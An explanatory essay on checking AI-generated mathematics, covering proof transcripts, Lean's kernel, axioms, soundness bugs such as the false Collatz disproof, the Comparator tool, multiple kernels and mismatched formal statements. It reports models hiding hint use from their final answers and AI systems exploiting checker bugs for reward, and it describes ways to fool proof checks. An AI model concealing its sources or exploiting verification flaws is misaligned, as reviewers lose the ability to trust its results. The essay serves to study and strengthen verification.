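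A transcript helps most by showing what the humans contributed. If a mathematician typed in the key idea, it will be in the log. But many systems carry summaries from one chat to the next, so the log that accompanies a paper may begin after the human has supplied the idea. Mossel therefore asks for the context of every chat that contributed to the result. In 2025 a team from Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used an AI system called AlphaEvolve to work on 67 research problems. Mossel praises the choice of problems and the time limit, but criticises the team for not publishing the full history of prompts and failures. Even a full history might not settle who thought of what in such a large project, because one person's insight could have reached the system through somebody else's chat, and ideas the researchers exchanged over coffee wouldn't be in any log.

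A full transcript of one successful run shows the dead ends within that run but not the other runs. Readers need to see those too to judge how heavily someone selected the result. A log of every attempt and the computing power it used would provide that information. Mossel also wants to know what the same researchers could have achieved with the same resources and no AI. Finding that out would take a controlled comparison, because no log contains the answer.

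Mossel concludes that a discovery attributed to an AI system is scientifically valid only if the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and the full transcript are all public. This is too strict a condition for accepting the result. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would be just as valid if Anthropic had deleted every record of how Claude found it, because anyone can compute the determinant. The condition makes more sense for claims about what the AI did by itself, although hardly any leading commercial model would meet it.

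### What transcripts are good for

Transcripts can still be very useful for deciding how to credit or check a result. They can show which ideas and corrections came from people. In Koren's comparison of working methods, for example, a log, unlike a finished paper, would show which of Codex's objections Koren accepted.

Transcripts can also reveal that a model took its answer from a hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the raw reasoning with the finished answers in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the raw reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A reader would therefore have found traces of the hint about a third of the time from the answers alone, and 88% of the time from both texts. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's open-weight model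 GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 answers contained a hint-related word, although 93% of the raw transcripts did.

Young counted these cases by searching for keywords, and some of them, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", can easily appear for other reasons. The search would also miss paraphrases. But the gap is too large for these errors to explain all of it, and it's a good reason to prefer raw transcripts to polished ones.

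Finding no trace of a source in a transcript is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes its answer from an outside source 20% of the time and that its transcripts never mention a source it didn't use. If it leaves traces 88% of the time when it does use one, as in Young's keyword count, then finding no trace lowers the chance that the answer came from a source from 20% to about 3%. If it leaves traces only 39.7% of the time, the lowest overall rate for any model in Young's other study, the chance is still about 13%. The rate may be lower still for the sources that matter most in research. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 worked through 445 logic puzzles and reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An uncredited paper that contains the right proof is a helpful hint,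 and if the model left traces of such sources only 2% of the time, the chance would stay at almost 20%.

The transcript helps most directly in verifying a result by showing which steps need checking. A referee can look for places where the model returned to the same step several times, assumed something it planned to prove later, or relied on a few numerical examples, and then check whether the finished proof fills the gap. The First Proof referees found that AI systems tended to gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes by referring to "standard arguments". If the transcript shows that the model tried to derive such a step, failed, and then called it standard, the referee can start by checking that step.

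An uneventful passage in the transcript is less informative, because the model may have copied a wrong sign into every later line without hesitating, and a reader who follows the transcript will copy it too. A one-line step also deserves attention if a specialist would have needed a page for it. The model may have worked it out correctly without showing the steps, or it may have guessed, and the line would look the same either way.

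## What does a proof checker certify?

When a proof checker accepts a formal proof, the formal statement follows from a short list of axioms, provided that the checker itself works properly. The person or AI system writing the proof must supply enough detail for the checker to derive every line from those axioms and the rules of logic. If a line doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof, however plausible the line looks to a reader. The formal statement may still differ from the one in the paper.

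### From a statement to an accepted proof

A very small Lean theorem is enough to show the procedure. This one states that if two things are both true, they are also both true in the opposite order:

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
#print axioms and_flip
```

Here p and q stand for any two statements, ∧ means "and", and h is the assumption that p and q both hold. The conclusion, q ∧ p, comes just before `:=`, and the proof follows it.

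Lean treats every statement as a type, or kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. So h is an object of type p ∧ q. `h.right` extracts a proof of q from h, and `h.left` extracts a proof of p. `And.intro` combines proofs of two statements, in the order given, into a proof of both. The whole second line is therefore a proof object. The kernel uses the rules for each part to work out that its type is q ∧ p, and accepts the proof because this matches the stated conclusion.

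If the author had typed `And.intro h.left h.right`, the type would have been p ∧ q, and the kernel would have rejected the proof. That slip is mathematically harmless, but the kernel makes the same comparison at every step of every proof, so it also rejects a step that needs −1 and gets +1, even on page 150.

People rarely write proof objects by hand. They mostly use tactics, short commands that build the objects for them. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* give the example `theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide`. The tactic `decide` produces a tiny proof object, and the kernel does the arithmetic itself while checking it. Other tactics build long chains of small steps. Either way, the kernel checks the finished object, so a faulty tactic will normally produce an object that the kernel rejects, not a false theorem.

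Real proofs also cite earlier theorems, mostly from Mathlib. The library contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). An author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can refer to it by name, because the kernel has already checked its proof in the same way.

### Axioms and missing proofs

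The command `#print axioms` in the example lists every axiom that the proof uses, including any that come in through earlier theorems. For `and_flip` the list is empty. Most serious mathematics in Lean uses some or all of three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Carneiro (2025) writes it as ∀ p, q, (p ↔ q) → p = q.
- `Quot.sound` applies when a mathematician groups objects by some relation. It makes related objects equal in the result, in the way that 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock are the same position on a clock face.
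- `Classical.choice` supplies a member of any collection known not to be empty, without specifying which member.

Mathematicians routinely accept principles like these. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed that ordinary set theory can be translated into the kind of type theory that Lean uses. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory strengthened with assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the strengthened set theory too, which would be a much bigger problem for mathematicians than a flaw in one proof assistant.

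The list of axioms also exposes gaps. An author who wants to postpone part of a proof can write `sorry` in its place and continue with the rest. `sorry` is an axiom called `sorryAx` that proves anything, so Lean accepts `theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry` with a warning. The warning is easy to miss in a large project. Lean's editor puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, but Lean's reference manual warns that the mark appears even when the theorem depends on an earlier one that contains `sorry`. The list of axioms will still include `sorryAx`. It will also include any axiom the author has added, which matters because anyone can "prove" a conjecture in one line after assuming it.

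*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how this strictness exposed a gap in a proof. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. With AI agents doing most of the typing, Fukui translated the argument into Lean, which confirmed the earlier reductions one by one. Formalising the last step required stating a separate claim that the manuscript had passed over and never proved. The First Proof referees had to find such gaps by reading.

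A list of axioms is specific to one proof and one version of Lean. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, reports a recheck of 26 of the site's own Lean files under a newer release. Two no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others now depended on `Classical.choice`, although nobody had edited them. In the case the site traces, Lean had found a different proof of a routine fact about whole numbers. The theorems were still true, but anyone repeating a check needs to know which version of Lean the original check used.

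### Why a small program can check a large search

Factoring 8,051 takes most people a while. If somebody suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication shows they are right, whether they used a clever method or tried five hundred wrong pairs first. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), notes from a lecture at MIT, describes a similar arrangement in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proof objects. The search for a proof can involve a mathematician, a buggy tactic or thousands of AI agents, none of which needs to be reliable.

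Writing a formal proof can take far longer than checking one. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write their first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas one of the newer Lean kernels can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

A kernel also gives the same result on the same proof every time, so earlier failed attempts don't weaken a formal proof. But a mistake in the kernel is just as repeatable. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a proof if the statement is true, but it can get a false statement accepted only by finding a bug.

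### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who began a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, addressed this problem on 12 November 2026 in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard's advice is to ask four questions about a Lean proof, particularly an AI-generated one, before relying on it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
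2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Answering the first question requires someone who can read both the mathematics and the Lean, since a formal statement may omit a condition or define a word differently. Computers can do most of the work of answering the other three, though some cases require quite large computers.

A Lean file is a set of instructions for building proof objects, so the kernel has nothing to check until somebody compiles the file. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard put the code in an isolated sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the machine. The compilation quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that it was impossible to make any claims about the proof without seeing it compile. The company then provided temporary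 access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. So a proof can be entirely public while nearly everyone who might want to check it lacks the hardware to compile it.

Even after someone has read a theorem's statement and compiled the code, the code may not prove what the statement appears to say. Lean lets authors invent notation and change how existing notation works, which is very useful for mathematicians but also makes it possible to display one theorem while proving another. For instance, a project could define its own `RiemannHypothesis` to mean 2 + 2 = 4 and hide the definition thousands of files away from the headline theorem. Everything would compile, but the theorem would establish only that 2 + 2 = 4.

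Successful compilation is good but not conclusive evidence that a proof is valid, partly because the proof's code runs on the same computer as the program that checks it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an example of such a failure. The security company was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to test a code review method when it found a bug in how Lean cuts up strings of text. The bug was outside the kernel, but Trail of Bits exploited it to make Lean 4.33.1 display its blue check marks beside a nonsensical few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

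Buzzard wrote that for many of the results OpenAI published in October, nobody had yet answered all four questions, but that there was no reason to expect any of the tests to fail.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's kernel itself had failed that summer, when it accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, produced with AI assistance, on 25 July 2026. It contained no `sorry`, and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another language, Rust, also accepted it.

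*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and co-founded the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it, explains what had gone wrong. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a small proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it has what programmers call a soundness bug, and can be made to accept the Collatz conjecture, its negation, or anything else.

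The mistake concerned inductive types, which authors define by listing the ways to build their members. A family tree, for instance, might consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. This definition is nested because the type being defined appears inside another type, the list. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type without the nesting. Some container types have "phantom" parameters, which are part of the type's description but don't affect anything stored inside it. The auxiliary type omitted these parameters, so the kernel never checked them. An author could put an expression that broke Lean's typing rules in a phantom parameter and use it to derive `False`.

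Lean's ordinary front end, which translates what people write into proof objects, checks these parameters and would have caught the bad expression. Kumar's code bypassed it by sending the definition straight to the kernel, which Lean allows programs to do. Someone later proposed restricting such programs, but de Moura calls this misguided. An attacker could also tamper with the compiled files or the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions without relying on earlier checks.

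De Moura's team had a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. According to Lean's release notes, a corrected version, 4.32.2, came out the same day. The bug had come to light through a sensational claim about one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the same trick had produced one false lemma inside a long proof of something everybody expected to be true.

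Nanoda had accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. It did check the phantom parameters, but when an expression extracted one component of a structure, as `h.left` does, nanoda failed to verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and it had been fixed in the current version, but the disproof had passed a week-old version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Breitner hypothesizes that models had simply become strong enough to find bugs of this kind.

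### Were proof assistants built to resist attack?

People have mostly used proof assistants to catch their own mistakes. A mathematician who wants to know whether a lemma is true has no reason to put a badly typed expression in a phantom parameter, and is very unlikely to do it by accident. But an AI system that developers reward whenever the kernel accepts its work gets the same reward for an exploit as for a proof. The Lean reference manual separates honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes but are trying to prove the theorem, from malicious ones that exploit the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. The label means that such proofs need the stronger checks, not that they are usually dishonest.

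After the Collatz episode, de Moura commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and predicted that this would keep happening (Openwall, 2026). Only days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found several more programming mistakes using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and further fixes followed in August.

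In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues that the design is partly to blame. Isabelle and its relatives in the HOL family start from a little logic and a simple theory of types, then construct recursive functions and inductive types by laborious proofs outside the kernel. A mistake in the construction can't introduce a contradiction, because the kernel still has to accept every step. Lean's kernel has the rules for inductive types built in. This is more convenient for the developers, but it puts complicated code in the one place where a bug can make everything provable.

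Paulson also objects to storing proof objects so that other programs can recheck them. They use a lot of memory, and Paulson had never heard of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Nanoda had just failed to catch one. But two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported that nanoda had caught every kernel mistake Selsam found. Those mistakes came from a deliberate bug hunt, not a published theorem, so Paulson is still right that rechecking had shown little benefit before 2026. But an AI system may also hunt for bugs deliberately, and using nanoda as a second kernel would have stopped attacks based on the mistakes Selsam found. For people mainly concerned with soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a version of HOL Light that its developers have verified. That may be good advice for a new project, but moving Mathlib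 or the 13-million-line Fermat proof to another system would take a lot of work.

### Isolated statements and independent kernels

Lean's developers have responded mainly by separating the parts an attacker can influence from the parts that decide whether to accept a proof. Their tool for this is Comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a short "challenge" file containing the theorem statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the untrusted author supplies a "solution" file. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data, which cannot run code. It then replays the proof through the kernel outside the sandbox. It accepts the solution only if the proof is valid, uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and proves the same statement as the challenge.

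Comparator also requires every definition used in the theorem's statement, directly or indirectly, to be identical, since a solution could otherwise keep the statement's wording but change what it means. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests AI systems on open problems, uses Comparator to judge submissions and keeps the AI and the checker in separate containers without network access. The AI can do anything in its own container, because the judges use only the submitted proof.

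The checks in the reference manual, which get progressively stricter, don't all guard against the same things:

| Check | What it catches | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks | Gaps in this theorem's own proof, honest bugs in tactics | `sorry` in an earlier theorem |
| List of axioms | `sorry` anywhere in the proof, added axioms | Code that slips in a theorem without a kernel check |
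| Replaying the compiled files through the kernel | Most theorems slipped in that way | Deliberately corrupted files, notation that changes the statement's meaning |
| Comparator with an extra kernel | Malicious code, bugs in only one of the kernels | A bug that affects every kernel used, a wrong statement in the challenge file |

Comparator alone would not have stopped the Collatz disproof, because the bad definition survived the export and the official kernel accepted it again. Extra kernels are meant to catch such errors, but they help only to the extent that they have different bugs. Lean4lean, a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the same flaw because he had adapted that part of the code from the official kernel. Nanoda accepted a bogus proof that exploited one of the August bugs, but Lean's developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it. Up-to-date copies of the two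 kernels together would therefore probably have stopped both exploits, with nanoda rejecting the Collatz disproof and lean4lean rejecting the August proof.

In October the Lean FRO began shipping Lean with four additional kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One is con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision and then proved consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that set theory contains objects that behave as the accepted definitions and theorems require. Since `False` has no model, con-leche can't accept a proof of it as long as the set theory is consistent. This would rule out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. Con-leche is also the kernel that checks Mathlib in 100 seconds, so the extra safety doesn't make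 it slower.

This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. But the proof could be wrong only if it accidentally exploited a bug in that kernel, and other kernels can recheck it. The compiler could also turn a correct program into a faulty one. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a proof that both kernels accept is well protected against compiler bugs.

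De Moura considers the work unfinished. Parts of the compiler still need verification, and the current way of exporting proofs won't scale to the billion-line libraries that people in the Lean community are already proposing. One existing project has passed 50 million lines.

### Certifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, about five weeks after the new kernels came out. Alpöge had written it with Claude, and it consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. It came with a four-page note but no readable version of the argument, so nobody could have refereed it in the usual way. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by going through Buzzard's four questions.

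The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points at which it equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find and are called trivial. According to the hypothesis, all the others have real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained a formal statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is 1/2. The trivial zeros are written as −2(n + 1), with n a natural number, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The statement excludes s = 1 because the function has no finite value there, but Lean has to assign it one.

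*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this statement and the definitions behind it before anyone had a proof. Experts in both Lean and number theory had reviewed the statement, and Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. This made the hardest of Buzzard's questions unusually easy to answer. Few research results concern a statement that was already in Mathlib.

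The code also compiled completely and without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code. He confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which ruled out tampering with the library. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the project and obtained the same exported proof.

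The compilation used Lean 4.33.1, the version in which Trail of Bits had produced its check marks for a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An error-free build in that version was not enough to show that a proof was valid, so the remaining checks mattered a great deal.

To check that the code proved the right statement, community members wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. It contains the hypothesis and four other theorems from Alpöge's release, including the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions closely related to zeta. Two separate tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorems matched those in the challenge. All five depended only on the three standard axioms, so none of their proofs relied on `sorry`.

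Sutherland then ran several kernels to test whether the proof was valid. Lean's own kernel replayed all 175,187 files without rejecting anything. Nanoda accepted the exported proof, which is more than 61 gigabytes unpacked, in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 of the proof's definitions and theorems in just over three minutes on 64 threads. Lean4lean also accepted every file, but Sutherland had to raise its step limit for five files with long calculations.

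The one apparent failure came from the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean, which did not process the proof because it used a kind of inductive type that they didn't yet support. This was not a rejection, since they had not found an error in the proof. The newer version of con-leche supported the type, and the joint statement the next day included both con-leche and con-ron among the kernels that had accepted the proof. By then the official kernel had also finished checking the exported version, a check that Sutherland's log had listed as still running.

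The certification could be wrong only if Mathlib's statement is not the Riemann hypothesis, despite the experts' vetting, or if the same false proof got past several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages. One of those kernels is con-leche, whose consistency rests on a proof of its own. The Collatz disproof got past two kernels by exploiting a separate bug in each. Getting past all of these kernels, especially con-leche, would be far harder, so the communities' statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof seems justified.

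The checking became easier almost immediately. Fukui reports that a rewritten version proving the same five theorems appeared on 25 November. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 1/150 as many as the original, and by the next day it had passed independent checks under six kernels.

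## Does the formal statement say what the paper says?

A formal statement can look exactly like a famous theorem and still be false. In the Xena Project post that sets out the four questions, Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Fermat meant positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. The faulty statement still compiles because Lean only requires a statement to be grammatical, but no proof of it can compile.

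This mistake makes the statement too strong, so anyone trying to prove it would soon get stuck and find out why. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice. If the statement had required positive numbers but mistakenly used n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, Lean would have accepted a proof of that one case, known since the eighteenth century, and the result would still have been labelled Fermat's Last Theorem in the file.

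With a disproof, the danger is instead that somebody has stated the conjecture slightly too strongly. An AI system asked to refute Buzzard's faulty version could do it in one line using zeros, and Lean would certify the refutation. Several of the best-known AI results of 2026 are disproofs, so this danger applies to them.

Sometimes the code states a different theorem from the paper's main one. Buzzard writes that 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and that in around 38 of these (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but not the main result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in such cases. Buzzard's impression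 is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete.

### A correct formal proof of a wrong argument

Even when the theorem in Lean is the theorem in the paper, the formal proof may not follow the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how easily this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a short written proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative in that range. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the factorised form gives −1.

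Bastounis and colleagues asked the chatbot to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative for x ≥ −1, and used it to write a valid Lean proof. The Lean proof showed that the theorem was true, but the written proof was still wrong.

They also tried a correct proof of the claim that if A is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero. The written proof changes the coordinates to make A diagonal, then adds up the squares of the remaining entries. The chatbot left out the change of coordinates, so its proof is different from the written one, though shorter and arguably better. It works because every entry in a symmetric matrix equals its mirror image, which makes the sum already a sum of squares. For a 2 × 2 matrix with a and d on the diagonal and b in the other two places, the sum is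 a² + 2b² + d².

The usual way of producing formal proofs explains this. The AI system starts from the written proof and revises its Lean version until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts a valid proof whether it follows the written one, repairs a mistake in it or replaces the whole argument. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, because someone would then have to compare the new text with the old one. The translation might still be useful, because if mathematicians can follow it and find it valid, they can use it in place of the original.

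### Four derivatives or five

The article's main case is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a solution could develop a singularity, which Quanta Magazine describes as a point where an infinitesimally small part of the fluid begins to flow infinitely quickly. OpenAI proved in September 2026 that this can happen. In the company's account, which Willison quotes, its agents found the argument after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

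Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that some of the intermediate results differ. One lemma is about solving Nφ = F for φ, where F is a smooth function on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined) and N measures the rate of change in one fixed direction. In the paper, the size of the first m derivatives of φ is at most a constant times the size of the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the code needs the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

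The extra derivative comes from a slightly different calculation. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers, where a larger |k| means a faster oscillation. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has a size of at most about 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4). Solving the equation can multiply that by 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to another (1 + |k|)^m. What remains is

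(1 + |k|)^(m+1) / (1 + |k|)^(m+4) = 1/(1 + |k|)³

The number of pairs at a distance of about r from the origin is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets 1/r⁴ instead of 1/r³, so its total is also finite. With only m + 3 derivatives, the total would behave like the sum of 1/r, which is infinite, so this method needs at least m + 4.

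The Lean estimate is weaker, because including more derivatives of F can only make the bound larger, but it was strong enough for the formal proof. The calculation above suggests that the paper's bound is correct, but Lean didn't check it. A mathematician who applied the lemma to a function with only m + 4 derivatives would be relying on that unchecked bound.

In another comparison, the bound and most of the argument for it had changed. The paper estimates a pressure term using a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that help to recover a fluid's pressure from its velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about these operators, and its bound also depends on how quickly the velocity varies from place to place. This route may well have been easier to formalise.

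Bastounis and colleagues dispute the paper's translation into Lean, but they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They make no claim about whether the written proof is right. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, which seems fair, because the formal proof doesn't cover all of the paper's lemmas and methods.

A wider gap of this kind appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI published six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly in both directions. One counterexample is enough to disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean theorem establishes one, using a count of objects called monopoles. The lead paper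 instead uses Khovanov homology. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but according to OpenAI's release note, the formal theorem does not cover that claim.

Kim Morrison, who helped develop the tools behind the lead paper, was delighted by the result. But Morrison (2026) points out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the Khovanov argument has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started a public project to formalise the argument.

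### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system could translate every piece of mathematics faithfully. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomial equations. Each contains n and other unknowns x₁, x₂ and so on, all natural numbers. For equation e, the textbook defines n_e as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in the other unknowns, sets r_e = 1/(n_e + 1), and remarks that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n_e exists.

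A formal statement doesn't always match the paper. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n (x₁ = n, x₂ = 0), so there is no smallest n for which it has no solution. Bastounis and colleagues think a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark in this case, but Lean will accept a translation. Its function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses `sInf` therefore gets n_e = 0 and r_e = 1, and the identity holds for a number that the textbook's definition leaves undefined.

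Deciding whether n_e exists is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, but suppose we had a device that could. We could use it to find out whether the equation has a solution for any particular n, because a program that searches for a solution stops exactly when there is one. We could then try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If n_e existed, we would eventually reach it, but if it didn't, we would go on forever without finding out. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method works in every case, even with the device, provided that the equations may have at least nine unknowns besides n. They then build more complicated definitions for which even stronger and stronger devices are not enough, and conclude informally that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational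 problem".

The theorem applies only to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a verdict that none is possible. It doesn't cover one that can answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues agree that a trustworthy system would sometimes have to give that answer. The theorem is also a worst-case result about an infinite family of sentences, so it doesn't rule out faithful translations of particular ones. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is about whole numbers, addition and powers, and translating it doesn't involve any hidden question about whether something exists. Similarly, programmers often prove that a particular program stops, even though no method works for all programs.

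In the textbook example, a Lean author could simply write "if n_e exists, then" in front of the identity. They wouldn't have to find out whether n_e exists, just as someone translating the book into French wouldn't. The new version is arguably weaker, because the textbook takes the existence of n_e for granted, but it makes the condition visible, whereas the default value hides it. The theorem also doesn't give human translators any advantage over AI systems, since no fixed procedure can settle every case, whoever follows it.

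The default values are the more useful lesson for ordinary work. Functions in Lean have to return a value even where mathematicians would leave them undefined. For example, 1/0 is 0. Anyone comparing a formal statement with a paper should look for places where a default value could change the statement's meaning.

A failure at Meta is better evidence that faithful translation is difficult in practice. In spring 2026 the company announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the code. Meta claimed in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and reported that the system had succeeded only with results already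 in Mathlib. These are forum comments, not a systematic audit, and newer models may do better. But the code had passed Lean's checks, and Meta had also checked it for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems.

### Six ways to state the wrong thing

The amount a person has to read can be surprisingly small. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the Lean files for the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, while the statements, which OpenAI had put in twelve separate files, take up 55.6 kilobytes, or about 1/379 as much. The statement of the counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups, is 223 lines long.

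Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right reader could get through those 223 lines in an afternoon. Checking that they are correct would take longer, because the twelve files support their 38 theorem statements with 218 definitions of their own, and a reader has to compare each definition with its standard meaning. The file on spherical codes has 60 definitions and the one on Connes's conjecture has 22, but the one on Ramsey numbers has only 3. Kallel and El Louadi criticise OpenAI for not using Mathlib's definitions, though they don't report how many of the 218 Mathlib already had. The repository gives the whole project's review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert had checked the statements, but they concede that someone may have read them without recording it.

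Kallel and El Louadi distinguish six kinds of mismatch between a formal statement and the intended one. The first is a change in the order of phrases such as "for every" and "there exists". Their example comes from Flyspeck, the project that formalised Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales's version was that inside a sphere of radius r, the filled share is at most π/√18 + c/r, where c is a constant. A single c was meant to work for every arrangement, but in 2017 a mathematician named Scharf noticed that Hales's version allowed c to depend on the arrangement.

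At r = 1,000, an arrangement with c = 10 can fill at most about 75% of the sphere. If c is 1,000, the limit is 174%, which rules nothing out. Without a single c that works for every arrangement, no radius is large enough to give a useful limit for all of them at once. For any one arrangement, though, c/r still shrinks to zero as the sphere grows, so the limit of 74% for the whole of space holds. The mismatch was fairly harmless, but it occurred in one of the most careful formalisation projects of its time.

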